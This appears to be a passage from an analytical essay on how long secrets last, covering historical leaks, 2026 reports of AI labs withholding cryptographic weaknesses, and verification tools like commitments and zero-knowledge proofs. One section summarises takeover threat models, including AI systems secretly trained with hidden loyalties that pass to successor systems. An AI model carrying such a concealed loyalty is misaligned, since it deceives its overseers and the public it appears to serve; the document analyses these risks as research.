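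The Manhattan Project still had many leaks. Its official history records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that mentioned the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

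German and Japanese intelligence heard rumours of the US atomic bomb project but got no further. Soviet intelligence had learned of British and American discussions of a bomb by September 1941, before the US Army set up the project. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed it information from Los Alamos at the same time, without knowing about one another. OSTI estimates that spying brought the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, forward by at least 12 to 18 months. A 1946 US law was meant to restrict all data on making and using atomic weapons to what Physics World calls "a carefully vetted few". It had been in force for about three years when the Soviet bomb exploded. Espionage partly explains the Soviet success, but Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without it.

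The next case, the invention of public-key encryption, involved very few people. In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver must share a secret key. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it. James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. It became known as RSA, after them. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until December 1997.

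Only GCHQ therefore had the method for about four years, but it kept its discovery secret for 24. The Americans had no reason to suspect that anyone had found the method before them, because rediscovering a deep secret doesn't reveal that anyone was hiding it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer. It attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these give information about the key. IBM researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they chose the cipher's components to resist it. The NSA already knew it too. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, having found that it broke several other ciphers but worked surprisingly badly on the American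 standard, where it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that his team had known about it all along. He explained that after talking to the NSA they had decided not to publish their design criteria, because these would have revealed the technique and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

Outsiders had known since the 1970s that IBM and the NSA were withholding the reasons for the cipher's design. Many suspected that the secret was a hidden weakness, but the unexplained choices had in this respect made the cipher stronger.

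| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders had it | Insiders acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 (first test) | August 1949, with help from spies | August 1945 |
| RSA-type public-key encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 1994 |

None of these secrets ended because someone went to the press. Spies shortened one, and other researchers caught up with the rest. Grimes deliberately excluded discovery by outsiders from his model, so it omits the factor that mattered most in the two cryptographic cases. These cases also cannot show how long secrets usually last, because the table would omit any discovery that GCHQ or the NSA made in 1973 and still keeps secret.

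### What AI changes

If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know. Suppose 100 people know about a project. The chance that any of them exposes it in ten years is 0.4% with Grimes's lower value of p and about 21% with his higher value. The wide gap shows that the three scandals don't give a precise estimate of p. With either value, though, the chance is far lower than for a project whose thousands of staff all understand what they are building.

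A lab is more likely to lose exclusive use of a method because a rival rediscovers it than because its own staff leak it. If another lab would reach the same result after a year on average, the rate of rediscovery is 1 per year. The rate at which 100 insiders would expose it is about 0.0004 per year with the lower p and 0.024 with the higher one. Cutting the group from 100 people to ten would therefore make almost no difference to how long the method remained exclusive. The leading labs use similar hardware and training methods and hire from each other, so a rival could plausibly take only months to repeat a discovery that mainly requires a capable model. A discovery that needed a rare experiment or a lucky idea might take longer.

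When someone rediscovers a secret, the public learns of it only if the new finder publishes. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis independently, learned that the NSA already had it, and kept quiet. The secret ended when two academics discovered the technique and published it. If only labs and governments with the same reasons for secrecy can repeat a discovery, several of them may have it without the public knowing.

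AI may also be easier to steal than the atomic bomb was. A spy who copied the bomb's design still needed a country that could produce plutonium, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief with enough suitable chips could run it immediately. The thief could then use it to find results and methods that the owner had not yet looked for.

Speed can also make a project easier to hide, because a faster project needs secrecy for less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, asks readers to imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. Grimes's formula would put the chance of exposure at about 10% if 125,310 people knew a secret for three months, compared with 70% for three years. The paper also argues that once AI contributes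 as much research effort as people do, its effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends hold. At a 25-fold annual rate, six months of secrecy would hide a fivefold increase in AI research effort.

A modest lead could also grow. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to do research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old rate. Keeping a secret for even a short time would therefore matter more than it did in the past, if the speed-up is real and does not depend on slow experiments or new factories.

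### An intelligence explosion out of public view

Several writers have argued that the transition could happen without most people knowing. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He thought huge numbers of such systems might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 and the core researchers to move into secure facilities. He also complained that the labs' security was so poor that their most important secrets would reach China before then.

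The whole forecast can't be judged yet, because 2027 has not begun. As of December 2026, the leading labs are still companies that sell their models to the public, and OpenAI's release of 372 results in one day is hard to reconcile with a general retreat into secrecy. The labs' decision to give their cryptographic findings to the government, and only an outline to everyone else, is closer to what he expected. But that decision concerns one especially sensitive subject and does not show that the labs are hiding their progress as a whole.

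*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 the company keeps its best research system for its own use. Only the team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies know what it can do. China soon steals the system. That October a whistleblower gives a newspaper a memo about a later system's dangerous behaviour, and the public is furious. So even in this scenario the secret lasts less than a year. The rival it was meant to exclude learns it first, and the public learns it months after the important decisions began.

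Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, made a more general argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Labs use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, while customers, journalists and many outside testers see a system only around its release. If the internal systems speed up the design of their successors, the gap between them and the systems outsiders have seen could widen without alerting anyone outside the lab. This could happen without any decision to hide it, because a lab might be too busy to prepare a release, or might earn more from using a system than from selling access to it.

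Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers people who intend to hide something. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse or talk. AI systems could replace many of them. The risks it describes are systems that are openly loyal to one leader, a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and secret loyalties. In the last case, someone trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and the system passes that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. Even most of the lab's own staff would not know there was anything to look for.

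One objection to all these scenarios is that AI research at this scale needs data centres full of chips, and outsiders can see the buildings, count many of the chips and estimate how much electricity they use. A large project is therefore hard to hide, but it is much easier to hide what an existing project is doing. For example, a lab could move its chips from serving customers to research. Customers might notice slower service, but they would have trouble telling whether a shortage had caused it.

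Labs' need for revenue and investment also works against secrecy, because the surest way to get either is to show people what their systems can do. A lab that stopped releasing models would lose customers to rivals within months. This pressure is strong while the lab needs customers and its rivals are close behind, so it is weakest in the situation the scenarios describe, where one lab has pulled well ahead.

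People inside the labs may also refuse to keep the secret. Researchers change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes become whistleblowers, and former lab employees helped write these warnings. The warnings have made the general possibility about as shallow a secret as it could be. A government that takes it seriously can ask labs what they are running internally, a question that would not occur to Pozen's fully deceived public.

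Finally, a superintelligence that nobody uses outside the lab changes little for anyone else. Using it to sell new medicines, win elections or disable another country's defences gives outsiders something to observe. They might still attribute the effects to a lucky scientist or an ordinary hacker, and might notice them only after it was too late to object.

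## What have AI labs withheld so far?

In 2026, AI labs withheld models that were unusually good at hacking, along with mathematical weaknesses those models had found in encryption that people still use. The labs announced some of the models right away but kept quiet about the weaknesses for months, and by 8 December they still had not told the public which kinds of encryption were affected.

### From private talks to a public warning

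In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

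In a blog post on 25 November, Aaronson revealed to a wide audience that the labs were "sitting on" one or more bombshells. He said he had this from several reliable sources. He was much less confident about what the bombshells were, and worried that the details had become garbled as people passed them on.

On 27 November, Aaronson clarified that the result he knew was coming was theoretical and would not imminently endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous findings, but had no specific information about them. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had proved right.

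The theoretical result came out on 30 November, when Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography. Outsiders had guessed the title of one of them a few hours earlier.

The US government confirmed the other findings two days later. In a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate press release that day, the NSA said that the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers together posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two descriptions could leave readers with different levels of concern, but they are compatible, since a threat can be serious and still some way off.

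Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the US government's call to replace older encryption faster. A mathematician who works on cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, said in a short statement on 3 December that it remained confident in its newer standards and planned to retire the older ones sooner. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms, and that its reassurance seems to concern the research Anthropic had published rather than the private disclosures.

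People guessed at what had been withheld, and Soghoian lists several guesses from well-connected experts. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both main types of public-key encryption on today's web were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes fears online that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

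The joint statement of 5 December answered a few of these questions. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's newer standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would finish replacing the older encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years.

### Did anyone pause?

Reporters and officials disagree about whether the NSA stopped the labs' cryptography research. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused some of its cryptography work. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

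In their statement two days later, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They wrote in the present tense about testing their models' cryptographic abilities and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed.

Reuters gave a more definite account the same day, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had effectively stopped in November. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

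I think some kind of pause probably happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, because three news organisations reported one, though their anonymous sources may overlap. The official statements are consistent with a pause. An agency could ask labs to stop looking for new attacks on encryption without slowing AI in general, and a lab that had agreed could keep testing its models before release. The publication of the lattice papers on 30 November doesn't show that Anthropic was still doing this research, since it could have finished the work earlier. The evidence about Google is weaker, and nobody has said publicly exactly what the labs agreed to stop.

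### The result Anthropic published

Quantum computers use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations. A large enough one could break much of today's encryption, including the kind based on factoring, but nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography is a family of methods that run on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem resembles school algebra with mistakes added. Suppose someone chooses two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, and publishes the equations

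3x + 5y = 47 and 2x + 7y = 57.

Anyone can solve these equations and recover the secret. But if the publisher first changes 47 to 48 and 57 to 56, the solution becomes roughly x = 5.1 and y = 6.5. A little trial and error would still find the right numbers when there are only two unknowns, but nobody knows a practical way to find them when there are hundreds and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock.

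Writing out all the coefficients makes the keys large, so the designers added a pattern. In the simplest version, each row of coefficients is a shifted copy of the row above, apart from some changes of sign. A table of 256 rows and 256 columns then takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 65,536. Anthropic's result weakened this family of problems, known as structured lattice problems. Aaronson recalls asking, when NIST chose them, why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure for a clever algorithm to exploit. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

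Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for very large keys. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³.

| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2⁷²⁹ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |

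The new method is a great theoretical improvement because its advantage keeps growing as keys get larger. But it is much worse at the smallest key size in the table, and far too slow to be practical at any of the sizes listed.

The 21 experts of the Cryptography Incident Review Group reached a similar conclusion about the real algorithm. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that they found it would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. They called its scale "galactic". It would also need a large quantum computer. Aaronson adds that systems using the new standards apparently do not currently rely on them alone, so an attacker would also have to get through another layer of protection.

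People disagreed more about the long term. Anthropic considered both standards among the strongest available, though the result lowered its confidence in structured lattices. Aaronson, writing a few hours before he could read the papers, thought the affected methods were no longer really "post-quantum". He expected cryptographers to fall back on lattices without the extra structure, because people often make impractical algorithms practical later. The NSA has announced no plans to give up ML-KEM.

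Cryptographers did not know about this result because it was kept secret. Once a group of them had the papers, they could work out within two weeks what it meant for systems in use, even if it takes longer to understand why the algorithm works.

### Should the labs have disclosed more?

The case for restriction is that attackers could use the details before defenders had replaced the vulnerable encryption. Replacement is slow, and the NSA warns that some devices with cryptography built into their hardware may need new parts. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the labs' work and build on it. This is a reason to limit the research as well as the publication, since unpublished findings can still be stolen.

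Altman defended the government's role on a podcast on 6 December. He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said the government should decide "who sees what when".

The labs restricted access to their findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. For support, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

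Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose their findings carefully and keep working, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, pausing research would leave defenders knowing less while rivals continue theirs.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had found the weaknesses by October and a Chinese lab followed 90 days later, that lab would have them by the end of January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might still be replacing their own encryption in June, and slower organisations for years after that. The real gap could be much longer or shorter, because general progress in AI is only a rough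 guide to when someone will make a particular discovery. The restriction is useful only for as long as it lasts, and the people imposing it have not said how long they expect that to be.

Soghoian thinks a ban on research would fail for the same reason. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The NSA is reportedly considering measures that would go further than a temporary pause. They include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and letting the NSA see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to see it.

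Soghoian also objects to how the government handled the disclosure. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet, and they would risk losing access if they spoke. He fears that everyone else will rush to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, which could take down important systems. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

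Naming the weak algorithm would help organisations that can't replace all their old encryption quickly decide what to replace first. Officials could reply that the advice is to find and replace old encryption whichever algorithm is weak, but that is enough only for organisations that can replace everything quickly. The name would also help attackers choose a target, though the warnings had already narrowed their search. At least one expert inferred a likely candidate from the algorithms the NSA had flagged.

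The lattice papers, by contrast, endangered nobody. Aaronson wrote on 30 November that he did not understand why Anthropic had not released them once the rumours started. One possible reason is that the company wanted outside experts to check them first. It had given them to members of the review group on 16 November, and when it published them it could link to the group's assessment, so readers got the result and an independent judgement of it together. But the delay meant that for several days people confused a harmless result with a dangerous one.

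Aaronson took much of the blame for that confusion. By his own account, hundreds of people on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger or worse, one demanded that his university fire him, and the *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying". He replied that he had only refused to lie when readers of his blog asked him directly.

Aaronson turned out to be right about the theoretical result and about the existence of other findings. His critics could still say that a true warning does harm if it is too vague to act on. But the government didn't name any algorithms in its warning of 2 December either, and that warning moved markets. Aaronson had at least distinguished what he knew from what he had only heard.

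### Withholding a model

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced the model and gave its reason, a leap in hacking ability, so people without access knew roughly what the model could do. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

They could also partly examine the reason. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

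Anthropic also published some of what Mythos Preview discovered. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because it took only a few hours to run against a weaker version of the scheme, according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

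Anthropic published the July attacks and the November lattice result, which it considered harmless in practice, and withheld the findings that affected encryption in use. This pattern fits its stated reason better than a wish to keep discoveries from competitors, because competitors would have learned something from all of the findings, including the published ones. The evidence is modest because outsiders have only the word of the companies and the government on how dangerous the withheld findings are.

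On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model widely but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The labs have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they have released, and the public knows much less about them. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the lattice result. Outsiders learned something about those models' abilities only because Anthropic published the result. Labs also withhold other evidence, such as the passages Anthropic redacted from a November report by the evaluator METR.

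VandeHei adds that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or explain how the government stopped them. If he is right, officials have been making decisions about AI that the public did not know enough to ask about.

### How deep the secrets were, and how long they lasted

| What insiders withheld | What the public knew at first | How long it lasted | How it ended |
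|---|---|---|---|
| The lattice result | Nothing | At least two weeks | Rumours, then publication on 30 November |
| The existence of the other weaknesses | Nothing | Probably months | Rumours, then the announcement of 2 December |
| Which encryption they affect, and how | That officials were withholding it | Still secret on 8 December | It had not ended |
| The NSA's reported request to pause | Nothing | Several weeks, or about two months if it began in October | Anonymous sources told reporters |
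| Access to a model like Mythos Preview | That it existed and why Anthropic restricted it | About two months | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards |
| The government's reported rejection of models | Nothing | Unknown | VandeHei reported it without details |

The deep secrets in this table became shallow within months, mostly because insiders talked. Grimes's formula from the previous section gives only about a 7% chance of exposure in four months, even with his higher estimate of how often people leak and 1,000 people who know the secret. But he studied whistleblowers, who risk much more than someone who hints to a colleague that a big result is coming, and such hints were enough to reveal that the labs were hiding something.

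Many people learned that the weaknesses existed, but nobody has published the attacks, which were the core of the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, perhaps the same ones, but this did not end the secrecy either, because both companies reported them to the government rather than the public.

The companies may not have been the first to find these weaknesses, which they say "have always existed". The NSA has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades, and it knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics published it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA also knew about these weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information can answer.

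## How could an outsider tell the unintelligible from the hidden?

When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant usually learns the decision but not the reasoning. The bank may be keeping the reasoning secret, or the applicant may lack the training to follow it. The software may also have learned its rules from so much data that even the bank's engineers cannot say why it turned the applicant down.

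Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, separated these causes in a 2016 paper on machine learning. The philosopher John Danaher explains her scheme in *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He calls the causes intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and admits that he used to conflate them.

Each cause of ignorance has its own remedy. Google keeps the details of PageRank, its method for ranking web pages, from competitors and from people who would use them to raise their own pages' rankings. A change in the law could end that kind of ignorance, or auditors could inspect the method on the public's behalf. Publication would do little for people who cannot read code, who need teaching or a journalist to explain the code to them. If even experts cannot make sense of the software's rules, the only remedy Danaher sees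 is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on those rules.

Intentional opacity fits the secrecy view. Illiterate and intrinsic opacity both fit the unintelligibility view, but training can overcome only illiterate opacity. Danaher's examples of intrinsic opacity also include programs that large teams have cobbled together from older code. These programs are hard to read for much the same reason as the AI's Unique Games paper, and someone could rewrite them more clearly.

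Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* had already separated two worries about government by algorithm. The "hiddenness concern" is the privacy worry that the people running these systems covertly collect and use personal data. The "opacity concern" is that the systems work in ways human reason cannot follow, so the people they govern cannot properly take part in the decisions. Opacity matches the unintelligibility view well, but hiddenness matches the secrecy view only partly, because a lab can withhold a mathematical discovery without taking anyone's data.

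*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a later reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only through the violations of rights and duties it causes. If so, the loan applicant may suffer the same wrong, such as having no way to contest the decision, whether the reasons for it are unintelligible or hidden, and so can't tell from the harm which they are.

### Is it understood, and is it public?

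Two questions sort most cases: whether insiders understand a finding, and whether they have disclosed it.

| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders understand it | The attack on HAWK, July 2026 | Differential cryptanalysis, before 1990 |
| Insiders do not understand it | The Riemann proof, on its release in November 2026 | The Riemann proof, between its completion and its release |

Anthropic published the HAWK attack with an explanation, and the main idea fits in a sentence. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack uses a symmetry in the scheme's lattice that nobody had exploited before.

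IBM's designers clearly understood differential cryptanalysis, since they built a cipher to resist it, but outsiders could confirm this only after others had rediscovered the technique. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government in 2026 probably belong in the same category. The companies said in a joint statement that the newer standards rest on different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses. They could hardly know that without some idea of what the attacks exploit, though this is an inference from a few sentences.

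The Riemann proof appears twice because it was private before it became public. Alpöge had not mastered the mathematics around it when he released it, so it was presumably no better understood before then. It may have been private only briefly. A lab could also keep a working attack secret for years even though none of its staff can explain it, but no such case is publicly known, and outsiders would have trouble discovering one.

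The table leaves out findings that are public but that almost nobody has noticed. A contributor to Hanson's 1998 symposium expected the singularity itself to go largely unnoticed. A small group might take off beyond view, and most people would "barely be aware" of it because it would not affect them. But the contributor thought the group would still depend on everyone else for physical power, which makes a complete disappearance unlikely. Smaller things do go unnoticed, though. For example, the results of the Tuskegee study were in medical journals for years, and a reader faced with 372 new mathematical results in a day could easily miss an important one. It makes sense for an outsider to search for public findings before accusing anyone of secrecy.

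### How secrecy and difficulty feed each other

Secrecy keeps the people best able to explain a finding from examining it. Aaronson, for example, had only the paper's title and some second-hand information when he judged that the affected lattice methods were no longer really post-quantum. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes what Aaronson added after the paper came out.

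Aaronson wrote that the "most important new piece of information" was how the attack scales. Keys in these schemes consist of blocks. Larger blocks slow the attack much less than anyone had expected, but its running time rises exponentially with the number of blocks. CIRG pointed out that the two NIST standards become stronger by adding blocks, while the size of each block stays fixed at 256, so the attack scales badly against them. Outsiders could have guessed at this limit from the words "small rank" in the title, but they needed the paper to see how much it mattered.

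Difficulty, in turn, provides an excuse for secrecy. A lab that wants more time can say that experts are still checking a result, and for hard mathematics this will often be true. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether a two-week delay is honest checking or stalling. A company that doesn't want to explain a decision can blame the complexity of its model, and few customers could dispute that.

Difficulty also makes missing work harder to notice. Flerov noticed that fission papers were missing from the journals because he knew what should have been there. If no outsider can follow a field, no outsider can notice such a gap, and a shallow secret may become a deep one, which outsiders don't know exists.

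On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that cryptographers had launched CIRG, a standing group of experts. At the time, no public evidence had confirmed a practical break in encryption. The group makes it harder for a lab to claim that there is nobody outside to consult.

### What outsiders could ask for

The most direct test is for the insiders to try to teach the finding to an independent expert who has agreed to keep the details secret. If the expert learns it, other experts are probably ignorant of it only because they lack access. The expert should also have to answer a question that the insiders did not cover, since someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it.

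The lattice result went through something close to this test. In the two weeks before publication, CIRG used AI models to help estimate how many quantum operations the attack would need, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group therefore understood the algorithm's behavior well enough to draw new conclusions. It is less clear how well they understood why the algorithm works.

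Failure is harder to interpret. The expert may have had too little time, or the insiders may be bad teachers. The insiders may not understand the finding either, in which case an AI system would have to do the teaching. They may also be explaining it badly on purpose, which is easy for a lab that wants to keep its method secret. Success is much harder to fake, at least if someone independent chooses the experts and sets the questions. The test can therefore give good evidence that something is hidden, but much weaker evidence that it is unintelligible.

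A second test is whether insiders can use the finding reliably on cases that outsiders choose. Outsiders can test the HAWK attack themselves by running the released code. For an unpublished attack, they could generate a hundred keys and ask the lab to break them. If the lab broke them all, outsiders would know that it had a working method and wasn't bluffing or mistaken. But people can run the HAWK code without knowing anything about lattices, so reliable use is poor evidence of understanding.

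Outsiders can also watch whether rivals reproduce the finding, though this is better evidence of how long a secret will last than of whether people could understand it. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in existing cryptography, which makes it less likely that such discoveries depend on luck or data particular to one lab. But without the exact dates, outsiders cannot tell whether a rumour from one lab prompted the other to look. More importantly, two labs with similar AI systems could both reach a result that no person at either lab can explain.

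### An update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a test should change an outsider's mind. Call a finding "hidden" if experts could understand it given access, and "unintelligible" if they could not. Then

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if hidden) / (chance of the evidence if unintelligible).

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's finding is equally likely to be hidden or unintelligible. The lab teaches the finding to a cleared expert, who then takes an exam on new cases. Say the expert has an 80% chance of passing if the finding is only hidden, and a 10% chance if it is unintelligible, because exams are sometimes too easy. After a pass, the odds that the finding is only hidden are 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to about 89%. After a fail, the odds are 0.2/0.9, so the probability drops to about 18%.

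Now suppose the mathematics is so hard that, even if the finding is within human reach, the expert has only a 30% chance of passing after two weeks. Failing would then lower the probability that the finding is within human reach only from 50% to about 44%, so the outsider should ask for a longer test.

A rival's success in reproducing the finding would be even weaker evidence. If a rival has a 60% chance of reproducing a hidden finding and a 50% chance of reproducing an unintelligible one, its success would raise the probability that the finding is hidden, rather than unintelligible, from 89% to about 91%.

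### Committing to a secret

Before arranging any of this, outsiders may want evidence that the lab has a finding. Cryptographers can provide that evidence without revealing the finding.

The simplest tool is a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string, or to find two texts with the same string. If someone publishes the hash of a sentence today and the sentence next year, anyone can hash the sentence and check that the two strings match. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment.

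Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper before its release so he could later prove he had known the title. Michael DeBono then used the AI models Gemini and Fable to recover it, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", as Aaronson put it.

DeBono could hash one guess after another until a string matched, without reversing the hash function. The 16-word title was guessable because mathematicians write titles in a conventional way and rumours had already revealed the subject. Sixteen words chosen at random would have been impossible to guess. If the title had ten uncertain places, with eight plausible options for each, there would be 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible titles. A computer that hashes ten million titles a second would try them all in under two minutes.

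Random data fixes this. Hoskinson could have generated 256 random bits, hashed them together with the title, and kept them secret until he revealed the title. Even someone who guessed the exact title could not then have confirmed it without trying up to 2²⁵⁶ strings of bits, a number with 78 digits.

A commitment shows only that someone had a text by a certain date. The text may be false, and its owner may not understand it. People can also cheat by publishing a thousand hashes of different predictions and revealing only the one that came true, so outsiders need to know how many commitments a person has made. Used honestly, commitments would suit the labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI committed to a description of each weakness on the day they found it, they could later prove the date without revealing anything in the meantime.

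### Proving it without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cite in arguing against slowing research, invented the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

Suppose a lab says it has coloured a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard. The lab can prove that it has one as follows:

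1. It swaps the three colours around at random, so that, for example, everything red becomes blue, and publishes a separate commitment to each country's colour, with fresh random data in each.
2. An outsider picks any border.
3. The lab opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the outsider checks that their colours differ.
4. They start again with a new swap.

If the lab has no valid colouring, at least one border fails in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the outsider has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad one each time, so the lab's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A lab with a valid colouring always passes. The outsider never learns the colouring, because the lab swaps the colours at random before each round and then reveals only two different ones. The commitments need random data even more than Hoskinson's did,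 since anyone could guess a country's colour in three tries.

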